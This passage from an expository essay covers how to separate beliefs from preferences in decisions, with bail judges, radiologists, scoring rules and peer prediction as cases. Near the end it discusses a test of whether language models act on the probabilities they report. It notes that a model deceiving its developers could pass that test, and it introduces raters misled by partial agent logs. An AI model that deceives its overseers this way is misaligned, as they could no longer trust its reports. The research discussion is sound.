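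The observer still has to assume that the doctor draws correct conclusions from whatever she looks at. This is the rational expectations assumption again, and if it fails, the observer will misjudge how bad she considers each kind of error. Suppose her threshold for treatment is 5% but she underestimates every risk by half. She will then treat only patients whose true risk is above 10%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm, when she actually considers it 19 times as bad.

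### When the doctor sees more than the record

Laidlaw and Russell's observer sees everything the doctor sees, but a researcher with a database does not. Suppose that, based on the records, each of 100 patients has a 10% chance of having a heart attack. In the examination room, the doctor notices that 20 of them are pale and sweating. Of these 20, 8 are having heart attacks, compared with 2 of the other 80, so her probabilities are 40% and 2.5%. If her threshold for treatment is 5%, she treats the 20 and sends the 80 home.

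To the researcher, all 100 patients look the same, and the doctor seems to treat a fifth of them at random. If he takes her threshold to be the probability above which she treats more often than not, he will put it above 10% and underestimate how much she worries about missed heart attacks. Even a researcher who learned which patients were sweating could only place her threshold between 2.5% and 40%.

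Decision makers do use information of this kind. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined court decisions in Harris County, Texas, and included a manual review of a sample of cases that the recorded data could not explain. In every one of them, the explanation was an error in the data or on a form, charges outside the county that the dataset left out, or details of the case that the judge had mentioned but nobody had coded.

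Unrecorded information also makes the outcomes harder to use. A court never finds out whether a defendant it jailed before trial would have turned up if released. If judges relied only on the record, researchers could estimate this from released defendants with the same record. But as *Man and machine* (2026) explains, if judges also jail people for reasons outside the record, jailed and released defendants are not random samples of the same population, and the jailed ones may have been riskier in ways that only the judge could see.

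### Bail judges in New York

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible if her beliefs were accurate. If none could, she is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

The data cover arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. After exclusions, the main sample contains 569,256 cases and 265 judges, who released 72% of the defendants. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000. Under New York's rules, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, which simplifies the problem. A false alarm therefore means detaining someone who would have appeared, and a miss means releasing someone who then fails to appear.

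Suppose a judge uses whatever she learns in the courtroom to estimate each defendant's risk of failing to appear, then detains those above her threshold and releases the rest. If her estimates are accurate, then in any group of defendants, the share of released people who fail to appear can be no higher than the threshold, and the share of detained people who would have failed to appear can be no lower. Suppose 40% of the people she releases from a high-risk group fail to appear, while at most 25% of those she detains from a low-risk group would have done so. Her threshold would have to be both at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. Rambachan calls this a misranking.

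Rambachan could find the "at most 25%" because rotating shifts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges detain 10 of every 100 defendants of some type, and 15 of the 90 they release fail to appear. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the total is at most 25 in 100. If a stricter judge detains 30 of every 100 similar defendants and 8 of the 70 she releases fail to appear, then at most 17 (25 minus 8) of the 30 she detains would have failed to appear, or 57%.

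The test also needs an assumption about preferences. A judge may be more reluctant to detain some people than others, and so have different thresholds for them. Rambachan therefore compared only defendants who shared the characteristics that might affect a judge's preferences, and assumed that all other characteristics affect only her estimate of the risk. He used four versions of this assumption, in which preferences could depend on no characteristics, on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony.

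The recorded characteristics divide defendants into 134,062 types, with about four cases each, far too few to compare. Rambachan trained a statistical model on the defendants whom other judges had released, used it to predict each defendant's risk, and sorted defendants into ten groups from safest to riskiest. Depending on the assumption about preferences, between 48% and 56% of the 25 judges failed the test. With this many tests, some judges would fail by chance, and correcting for that reduced the figure to between 20% and 32%, or five to eight judges. The published version, Rambachan (2024), keeps the estimate of at least 20%.

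These judges tended to underreact to risk. They acted as if the difference between the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants were smaller than it was. Their worst misrankings all involved defendants near one of these extremes.

The 20% is a minimum, because a judge who passes the test may still have false beliefs that the data are too weak to expose. A judge who fails may have accurate beliefs but unusual preferences. If she hates to jail people with clean records, she will release some of them at a risk for which she would detain other defendants, and the test will count this as a prediction mistake. Rambachan proves that the test has to assume something about preferences. If every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's preferences, and the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as similar released ones, then any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of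 preferences. And without some limit on how the detained defendants might have behaved, any pattern could also have come from a judge with perfect private information. Outcome data therefore narrow down what a judge might believe, but concluding that she is mistaken still requires an assumption about what she cares about.

Rambachan also compared the judges with an algorithm that released or detained people according to predicted risk. When the algorithm decided only the extreme cases of judges who had failed the test, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better. The measure of results combined failures to appear with detentions and made the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. When the algorithm decided every case, the results could be up to 25% worse than the judges', depending on how harmful one considers an unnecessary detention. Rambachan's explanation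 is that judges have useful private information about the less extreme cases. If so, a system that treated every departure from its own predictions as an error would discard that information.

### Radiologists who differ in skill

Two doctors with the same preferences can also make different decisions because one of them is better at telling who is sick. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studied radiologists looking for pneumonia, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. Here the missing outcomes are those of treated patients, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. But an untreated patient who has it usually gets worse, so Chan and colleagues counted a miss whenever a patient went home without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia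 within ten days.

Patients reach radiologists more or less at random, depending on who is on duty, so the radiologists see similar patients. Even so, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise her chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. The usual explanation, that some radiologists are more cautious than others, can't account for this alone, because more cautious radiologists would then miss fewer cases. The standard statistical method, taken at face value, would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia causes pneumonia.

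Some radiologists can be ranked by skill from their diagnosis and miss rates, without knowing their preferences. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses 9 patients in 100 and misses 1, while another diagnoses 12 and misses 2. Lowering the threshold for a diagnosis can only reduce misses, so the second must be worse at reading X-rays. A third diagnoses 8 and misses 3. If she were as skilled as the first, diagnosing one fewer patient could add at most one miss, so she must also be less skilled. A radiologist who diagnosed 8 and missed 2 might be as skilled as the first but less cautious.

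Chan and colleagues went beyond such rankings by fitting a model in which each radiologist sees a blurred version of how sick the patient is. Her skill is the correlation between what she sees and the truth, and her preference is how bad she considers a miss relative to a false alarm. The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, the radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.60 to 7.91. By the formula above, the average implies a decision threshold of 1/7.71, or 13%, and the range implies thresholds between about 11% and 15%. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses.

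Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, gives the model's formula for how suspicious an X-ray must look before a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia. This cutoff depends on skill as well as preference. Suppose the disease is as common as estimated, and two radiologists both treat a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. If their correlations, which measure skill, are 0.93 and 0.76, the first would diagnose about 9.5% of patients at risk and the second about 11.8%. Both diagnose when they think the chance of pneumonia is above 13%, but the less skilled one has more patients she can't confidently rule out. An observer who ignored skill would conclude that she cares more about missed pneumonia. A hospital that made both diagnose at the same rate might leave patients worse off.

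This separates skill from the cutoff but does not fully separate beliefs from preferences. A page from the published study, reproduced by Autor, describes an alternative version in which everyone has the same preferences and some radiologists are wrong about their own skill. Suppose a radiologist with a correlation of 0.76 thinks hers is 0.93, and she considers a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. She will trust her reading too much and set her cutoff too high. An observer who assumes she knows her own skill will calculate that she considers a miss only about 5.1 times as bad. To tell overconfidence from a lower concern for missed pneumonia, someone would have to ask her how accurate she thinks she is.

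### When the costs are known

Suppose a hospital has decided that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and it wants a program to read X-rays accordingly. Engineers commonly build such weightings into the program's training, assuming that a program trained on the hospital's objective will serve it best. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it failed.

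Programs of this kind output a probability for each diagnosis. In ordinary training, the penalty for each X-ray is −log of the probability that the program gave to the correct answer, and the program minimises its average penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Weighted training multiplies the penalty by 99 whenever the patient has pneumonia. In the simple case with two possible answers, a program that thinks pneumonia has probability q then does best to output

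99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This turns 1% into 50%, 10% into 92% and 50% into 99%. If the hospital treats everyone whose output is above 50%, it treats everyone whose real probability is above 1%, as its costs require. It could instead train the program without weights, so that the output is the real probability, and apply the formula afterwards. If the program had learned equally well from both kinds of training, the decisions would be identical.

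But the penalty also affects what the program learns. Autor and colleagues distinguish between choosing, which means turning a probability into an output, and learning, which means finding out from the X-ray what the probability is. Weighted training gives the right incentives for choosing, but it can weaken the incentives for learning. Suppose the program puts a group of X-rays at 50%, but by looking more closely it could separate them into one half at 90% and another at 10%. Under ordinary training, this is a large improvement. Under weighted training, the outputs would move only from 99% to 99.9% for one half and 92% for the other. With both sets of weights scaled to the same total, the average penalty would fall by only about 1/21 as much as under ordinary training. Scaling all the weights up does not help, because engineers would compensate by making the program learn in smaller steps.

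A program that is just starting to learn probably has to recognise clear cases of pneumonia before it can judge faint ones, and weighted training gives it little reason to learn the clear cases. This could be a problem even for a hospital that treats at 1% and so has no need to tell 10% from 90%. Weighted training does give a slightly stronger incentive to make distinctions close to 1%. For instance, the incentive to separate a 1% group into halves at 0.1% and 1.9% is about 15% stronger than under ordinary training. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could work better where the early learning is very easy.

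They ran the comparison on chest X-rays and on two standard collections of small photographs. For the X-rays, they gave the heavier penalty to missing each of four conditions in turn. For the photographs, the heavier penalty was for missing cats in one collection and maple trees in the other. They trained each program five times and measured the average penalty on new images, always using the 99-to-1 weights.

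| What is costly to miss | Penalty with weighted training | Penalty with weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Weighted training therefore did worse on the measure it was minimising. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied afterwards beat the best of the five runs with weighted training. The final classifications changed less, since a better probability often leads to the same decision. Applying the weights afterwards raised a score for correct classifications, which used the same weights, by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lungs, and left it unchanged for the other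 two chest conditions. But programs trained without weights did worse than the weighted ones if nobody adjusted their outputs afterwards.

The researchers chose the ratio of 99 to 1 themselves. The radiologists in the veterans' hospitals behaved as if the ratio were about 7 to 1, and a milder ratio distorts the incentives less. The experiments also cover only classification, where a single formula can apply the costs at the end. Autor and colleagues leave open whether anything similar works for systems that take a series of actions.

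In classification, keeping probabilities and rewards separate is useful even when it improves accuracy only slightly. If the hospital later adopts the radiologists' average ratio of 6.71, a program that outputs probabilities needs no retraining, because the hospital only has to move the threshold from 1% to 13%. If the program had instead learned to copy the radiologists' diagnoses, its answers would combine their reading of the X-rays with their views about how bad it is to miss a case. The hospital could adjust the program to diagnose more or fewer patients, but it could not tell from the program's answers which of the radiologists' diagnoses came from caution and which from misread X-rays.

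## Laboratory experiments that ask people for probabilities

A radiologist who overrates her skill and one who worries less about missing pneumonia may diagnose it in the same number of patients. A researcher could try to tell them apart by asking each how likely a given patient is to be ill. But their answers may depend on how the researcher words the question and pays for replies, whereas the hospital records their diagnoses whether or not anyone studies them.

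### Manski's argument for asking

Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that economists cannot learn much about decisions under uncertainty from data on choices alone. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money. They split the money as proposed if the other player accepts, and neither gets anything if he refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. But a selfish proposer might make the same offer because she expects the other player to refuse anything less.

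Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, each with one of two rewards and one of three sets of expectations. These are his results for a sum of $100. The fair-minded proposer tries to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs.

| What the proposer expects | Offer if she is selfish | Offer if she is fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
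| It rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| It rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50. If we also knew what the proposer expected, an offer of $50 would show that she was fair-minded in the first row and selfish in the third. In the second row both kinds of proposer offer $50, so we could not tell them apart even with a perfect report of her expectations.

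The usual alternative to asking people for their beliefs is to assume rational expectations, an assumption that Manski considers extremely implausible in many cases. A student deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree would add to her earnings. Labour economists have studied this question at length and still disagree, so the student is unlikely to know the answer. A wrong assumption about her beliefs can also lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about what she wants. If students ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

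For decades, most economists refused to collect data of this kind, on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the evidence behind this principle and found little. It consisted mainly of a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen, and of studies from the 1950s and early 1960s in which people's descriptions of their financial prospects predicted their purchases poorly.

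The surveys' use of words instead of numbers was part of the trouble. "Fairly likely" means different things to different people, and a forced choice gives even less information. If 60% of voters say that they are more likely to vote for Gore than for Bush, and everyone votes for one of the two, Gore's expected share could be anything from 30% to 80%. It would be 30% if his supporters were all wavering at 50% and Bush's were certain, and 80% if the reverse were true. In a small pilot poll before the 2000 election, Manski asked 50 people for probabilities as well. Of the 36 who said they would definitely vote, one put the chance of voting at 80% and another at 85%.

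People were as willing to give probabilities as to answer ordinary survey questions. A harder objection is that survey respondents have no incentive to answer carefully or honestly. Manski concedes that nobody can refute this directly, because nobody can observe what respondents think, but he knows of no evidence that the problem is worse for questions about expectations than for other survey questions. Experimenters have generally preferred to offer money as an incentive.

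### Paying for an honest probability

The obvious payment scheme encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 70% likely, and an experimenter pays her one dollar for each percentage point she gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer earns her $70 if it rains and $30 if it doesn't, or $58 on average. If she says that rain is certain, she earns $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, or $70 on average.

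A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person who maximises her expected payment does best by reporting her true probability. The simplest is the quadratic rule. If q is the reported probability of rain and the highest possible payment is $100, it pays

100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if it rains, and

100 × (1 − q²) if it does not.

For someone whose true probability is p, the expected payment works out as

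100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²]

She can affect only the last term, which is the squared gap between her report and her belief, so she does best by reporting her belief. If her belief is 70%, she earns $79 on average by reporting 70%, $78 by reporting 60% or 80%, and $75 by reporting 50%.

This derivation assumes that she is risk-neutral, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Suppose instead that the value of money to her is the square root of the amount, so that $100 is worth only twice as much as $25, and ignore any other money she has. An honest report of 70% gives her $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't. Reporting 65% gives her $87.75 or $57.75. She loses a little in the likely case and gains more in the unlikely one, when she has less money and each extra dollar is worth more to her. Her best report is about 65%, and if her belief were 90%, it would be about 83%.

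An experimenter who gets an answer of 65% can't tell whether it comes from a risk-neutral person who believes 65% or from this woman, who believes 70%. A paid report is a choice, so like Alice's fold in the poker hand, it depends on what the person wants as well as what she believes.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes removing the effect of risk attitudes by paying in chances of winning a prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the number is larger than the squared error of the report. If she reports 70% and it rains, the squared error is 0.09 and she has a 91% chance of winning. If it stays dry, the squared error is 0.49 and her chance is 51%. These are the payments of the quadratic rule with dollars replaced by percentage points, so she again does best by reporting honestly. If 70% is her true belief, her overall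 chance of winning is 79%.

There are now only two possible results, the prize or no prize. She prefers the prize however she values money, so she should want the highest chance of winning it. But the rule works only if she cares about the overall chance of 79%, not about the 91% and the 51% separately.

### What happened when people could see the payoffs

Early tests suggested that the binarized rule worked better than the quadratic rule, and it soon became the preferred method. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it with a question whose correct answer participants already had.

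Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw two urns, one red and one blue. The experimenters told them the probability that the red urn would be randomly selected (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), then asked how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the $8 prize only had to repeat the number. The students then saw two balls from the selected urn, one at a time, and revised their answer after each. They did this for ten rounds, with about 60 students in each group.

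All the groups learned that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the prize. They differed in what else they knew about their chances. The table shows how often the first answer in a round differed from the probability the students had just read.

| What the students knew about their chances | All rounds | True probability of 50% | Other true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
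| The chances for any answer they considered | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Both groups that saw the figures gave more false answers than the two that did not. In the first group, 15% reported the right number in every round, compared with 50% of the group that was told nothing more. The first group's false answers missed by 17 percentage points on average. A fifth group began without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning its answers had given it. The share of its answers that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

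The errors in the first group also tended towards 50%. When the true probability was not 50%, 54% of the false answers lay between it and 50%, and 33% lay between it and the nearer end of the scale. Students who had not seen the figures showed no such tendency.

The payoffs may explain this. For a true probability of 80%, the honest answer gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. An answer of 70% gives 91% and 51%. To someone who looks at the two figures separately, losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 seems worthwhile, and it lowers the overall chance only from 84% to 83%. An answer of 50% guarantees a 75% chance whatever the urn, and some students said afterwards that they had chosen it for this reason. The calculator removed the pull towards the centre but not all of the extra false answers, so poor arithmetic seems to be only part of the explanation. Measured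 attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false answers.

Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs. They offered 162 participants the same pairs of winning chances as plain lotteries, and told them the probability that each half of the pair would count. Most participants did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When one half had a 20% probability of counting, 51% chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one. This is good evidence that the payoffs cause the distortion. The quadratic rule had a similar problem, as 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the payoffs and 25.6% when they didn't.

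Repeating a number is unusually easy, but the later answers, which required judgement, showed the same tendency. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and the ends of the scale, 11.6% of the answers in the first group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without figures. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the same data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre, but they did not run a new experiment.

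Errors of this size can change a conclusion about what people want. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men and women added up numbers and chose between a fixed payment per sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. Among people who performed equally well, men entered the tournament more often. They may have liked competition more or been more confident of winning, and participants' reported beliefs were meant to distinguish these explanations.

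When participants did not see the payoffs for their reports, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women rated theirs. Taking these beliefs into account reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 percentage points to 15. When participants saw the payoffs, the difference in confidence was only 4 points, which could easily have been chance, and taking beliefs into account did not reduce the entry gap. A researcher with only the second set of data would have attributed the whole gap to a taste for competition.

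Payment sometimes helps. Danz and colleagues cite earlier research in which proper scoring rules produced better reports than other payments, and payment produced better reports than no payment. More recently, however, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment schemes with simply asking people online, and *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises their finding that schemes with better theoretical properties do not always produce better data. The students who knew least about their payoffs were also, in effect, just answering the question. Most people seem to say what they think when nothing tempts them to do otherwise, at least in experiments about coloured urns.

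Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the payoffs, since incentives are meant to encourage honesty. They suggest asking for less precise answers, which allow simpler payments. If a person's choice depends on whether she thinks an event is more than 30% likely, an experimenter can ask only whether she does. This would work for a hospital that knows its doctors treat for pneumonia when they think its probability is above 13%. It helps less when the observer is trying to learn the threshold, because he doesn't know which cutoff to ask about.

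### Round numbers and 50%

Survey answers are coarse as well. According to Manski, people use single percentage points near 0 and 100 and otherwise mostly round to the nearest 5. How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. Suppose a doctor says she treats patients whose chance of disease is above 5%, but her real threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 7%. She might then consider a miss anywhere from 32 times (at 3%) to 13 times (at 7%) as bad as a false alarm.

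Answers also bunch at 50%, though Manski does not find this excessive. An answer of 50% is hard to interpret because a person may think that an event is as likely as not, or she may have no idea. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a short article about their research, Enke and Graeber recall that in 2011 intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates between 30% and 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama called it a coin flip, which Enke and Graeber interpret as a way of saying "I don't know".

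*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) measured this kind of doubt in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants learned the starting probability of each of two possibilities, received evidence, and reported a new probability. They then said how certain they were that the correct answer lay within a two-point window around their own. In more than 90% of cases, they were less than fully certain.

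The less certain people were, the closer their answers were to 50%, at every level of uncertainty. Harder calculations made people less certain and moved their answers further towards 50%. In the model behind the study, a person works out the answer imperfectly and mixes the result with a default. If the default is 50% and has a weight of 40%, a person will say 26% when the right answer is 10%, and 74% when it is 90%. If the event is a misfortune, the first answer looks too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, although both result from the same adjustment.

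Enke and Graeber do not claim to know whether people's doubts cause the compressed answers or only accompany them. For someone trying to infer rewards, it also matters whether the person acts on the compressed number. If she does, 26% is the right belief to use in explaining her behaviour, even though it is a poor estimate of the facts. But it will mislead if she says 26% only because the experimenter wanted a figure. Measuring certainty takes one extra question and at least shows which answers need more caution.

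Asking for a single probability may be a mistake. Manski suggests letting people report a range when they can't settle on one number, and his later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, covers work by researchers who question the usual assumptions about people's expectations. A range reflects what a person knows more accurately, but it also leaves more possible rewards consistent with her behaviour.

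### Having a stake in the answer

Participants in the urn experiment cared which urn the draw had selected only because it affected their payment, but people outside the laboratory usually have other reasons to care about the events we ask them about.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance of drought. She will have $25,000 if there is a drought and $100,000 otherwise, and she values money by its square root. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to her in a drought. If an experimenter offers a small payment under the quadratic rule, she can use her report as insurance, by overstating the risk so that more of the money arrives when she needs it. In general, if an extra dollar is worth k times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the best report is

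q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 2 and p = 30%, the farmer reports 46%. A dealer in irrigation pumps might have the opposite fortunes, with $100,000 in a drought and $25,000 otherwise, so k is 1/2. If he also believes the chance of drought is 30%, he reports 18%. The binarized rule does not correct this distortion, because the prize is worth more to the farmer in a drought.

If we knew k, we could work backwards from the report to the belief. Without it, a report of 46% could come from a belief of 30% with k = 2, a belief of 46% with no stake, or a belief of 63% with k = 1/2. As in the poker problem, we need to know part of the reward to learn the belief, but we asked for the belief in order to learn the reward.

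The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed the problem in the 1980s. Karni and Safra took the pessimistic view in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). In *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), Karni extended the point to the standard definition of a person's probabilities, which is based on the bets she would accept. That definition assumes money is worth the same to her whichever event occurs. The axioms of decision theory do not imply this, so the probabilities that explain her bets need not be the ones she believes.

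Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, offered a partial remedy, an experimental design for people whose rewards depend on the event. But it requires them to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the Pittsburgh students did not reliably choose even the highest chance of a prize. Experimenters can also avoid creating new stakes. If a player earns money both from a game and from predicting her opponent's move, she can insure herself by predicting the move that would hurt her. Experimenters often prevent this by paying for only one decision, chosen at random, as Danz and colleagues did with the three answers in each round. This protects against stakes inside the experiment, but not against outside stakes such as the farmer's crops.

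People may also have reasons to care what probability they report that are unrelated to payment for the report. A doctor who has sent a patient home has a reason to say that the risk was 1%, because saying 10% would make her look careless. An experimenter would have to offer her a lot of money to outweigh her concern for her job.

### Questions that nobody can check

A scoring rule needs an observed outcome, so an experimenter can't use one for a judge's belief about what a defendant she jails would have done if released. The same is true of a college student's belief about what she would have earned without college, because, as Manski points out, she never learns the answer. Other questions, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a joke is offensive, have no separate fact to check.

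Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben have seen the same film and a website asks each of them whether it was good. Past ratings show that if one viewer likes a film, another likes it 70% of the time, and if one dislikes it, another likes it 30% of the time. If Ana says the film was good, the website treats her answer as a forecast of a 70% chance that Ben will say the same, and pays her for that forecast by the quadratic rule.

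If Ana liked the film and Ben is honest, she earns 79% of the maximum payment on average by telling the truth. If she instead says the film was bad, the website forecasts a 30% chance that Ben liked it, and she earns only 63%. So Ana does best by being honest if Ben is honest, even though nobody establishes whether the film was good.

Dishonest answers can also be stable. If Ana and Ben both say that every film is good, the website forecasts a 70% chance that the other viewer will say "good", the other viewer always does, and each earns 91%. That is more than they would earn by watching the films and answering honestly. The method also starts from an assumption about Ana's beliefs, because the website has to know how one viewer's opinion relates to another's and Ana has to agree with its figures.

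The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the organiser to know those figures. Each person gives her own answer and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. She earns points for good estimates, and for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The score for the answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. Suppose 40% of employees say that they have broken a safety rule, when the average prediction was 25%. The score for admitting it is ln(40/25), or 0.47, while the score for denying it is ln(60/75), or −0.22.

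The idea is that people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else. An employee who has broken the rule will think rule-breaking is more common than her colleagues realise, so she expects the honest answer to be surprisingly popular. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, draw the correct conclusions from their own case, and expect the others to be honest.

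Both methods reward a person according to how her answers compare with the group's, so they work poorly when she knows something that the others don't. If every viewer has misunderstood the film in the same way, neither method will reveal the mistake. Both are also harder to explain than the binarized rule, and people's responses to that rule suggest caution about any scheme that relies on participants working out what is best for them.

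### Whether people act on the beliefs they report

Despite these problems, answers to plain survey questions do contain information about what people will experience and do. Manski cites a large American study in which people in their fifties and early sixties estimated, in 1992, how likely they were to live to 75. Those who died within the next two years had given an average of 45%, compared with 65% for those who survived. In 1966, the economist Thomas Juster found that the probabilities consumers gave for buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers did.

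The accuracy of people's estimates varies with the subject. In a 1994 survey, men put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15% on average and women at 21%, and in the following year 18% of each group reported having been out of work. The same people put their chance of being burgled at 16–17%, but the real rate was 3–5%. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at about 20% on average, compared with a historical rate of 0.4%. Many large surveys now ask for probabilities about health, work and investments.

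An inaccurate answer can still be useful to someone inferring a reward. A woman who buys an expensive alarm because she thinks a burglary is 17% likely may care no more about her belongings than a neighbour who thinks the risk is 3% and buys nothing. Her answer of 17% is useful if she acted on that belief when she bought the alarm, and comparing it with the actual burglary rate cannot show whether she did.

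*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models act on the beliefs they report. The same idea can be illustrated with Alice. Suppose that in each of 100 poker hands she says there is a 30% chance that Bob is bluffing, and that she calls in 40 of them and folds in 60. If she acts on that 30% belief, then whether she calls or folds depends on chance or on something unrelated to Bob's cards, so he should be bluffing about equally often in both groups. If he was bluffing in 18 of the 40 hands she called (45%) but only 12 of the 60 she folded (20%), she must have been acting on something that her report left out.

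More formally, once we know the report, the action should carry no further information about the outcome. The test requires neither an accurate report nor any knowledge of what Alice wants. If she wanted Bob to win the pot, she would call when she thought he had the better hand, and a hidden belief would still produce a difference between the two groups.

A person who reported random probabilities and also acted at random would pass the first test. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test, that choices should change with the reported probability in a consistent direction. As the reported chance of illness rises, for example, a doctor should move towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. They prove that if both conditions hold, some roughly rational agent who believed the reports would behave exactly as observed.

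The tests covered four set-ups of language models from 2025: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each patient, a model gave a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the models' decisions contained information about the patients that their reported probabilities did not. This extra information was often slight. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5–6% for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six fell in between.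 A developer could therefore use the reported probabilities as a rough guide to why a model made a decision, after checking them for that model and task.

The tests cannot establish that an agent holds the belief it reports, because a model that consistently acted on a false probability to deceive its developers would pass both. The proof also has to restrict preferences, as Rambachan's test of judges did. It assumes that the agent's rewards depend only on its action and the outcome, not on other details of the case.

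To apply the test to people, researchers would also need to learn the outcomes, which rules out cases that depend on an option nobody chose, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They would also need to collect the probability and the decision so that neither influences the other. A language model can give its probability in one conversation and make its decision in another, with no memory of the first. If a researcher asks a doctor for a probability before she decides, the question may change her decision, and if he asks afterwards, she may choose a number that justifies it.

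## Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Developers rarely ask raters for probabilities, even though a rater's preference between two outputs depends on what she thinks the AI did. When the output is a short answer to a simple question, she can see everything that matters. But an AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands and read web pages that she never opens, so she must infer what probably happened from a log or a final report.

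### How the rater's score depends on her beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees its whole environment, but the rater sees only an observation, such as a log. She assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the observation, and her score is the expected reward under those probabilities.

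When she compares two logs, her choice follows the usual exponential formula, applied to these scores. Standard RLHF treats her score for a log as a score for what the agent actually did. With enough comparisons, training therefore favours the policy whose logs look best to her.

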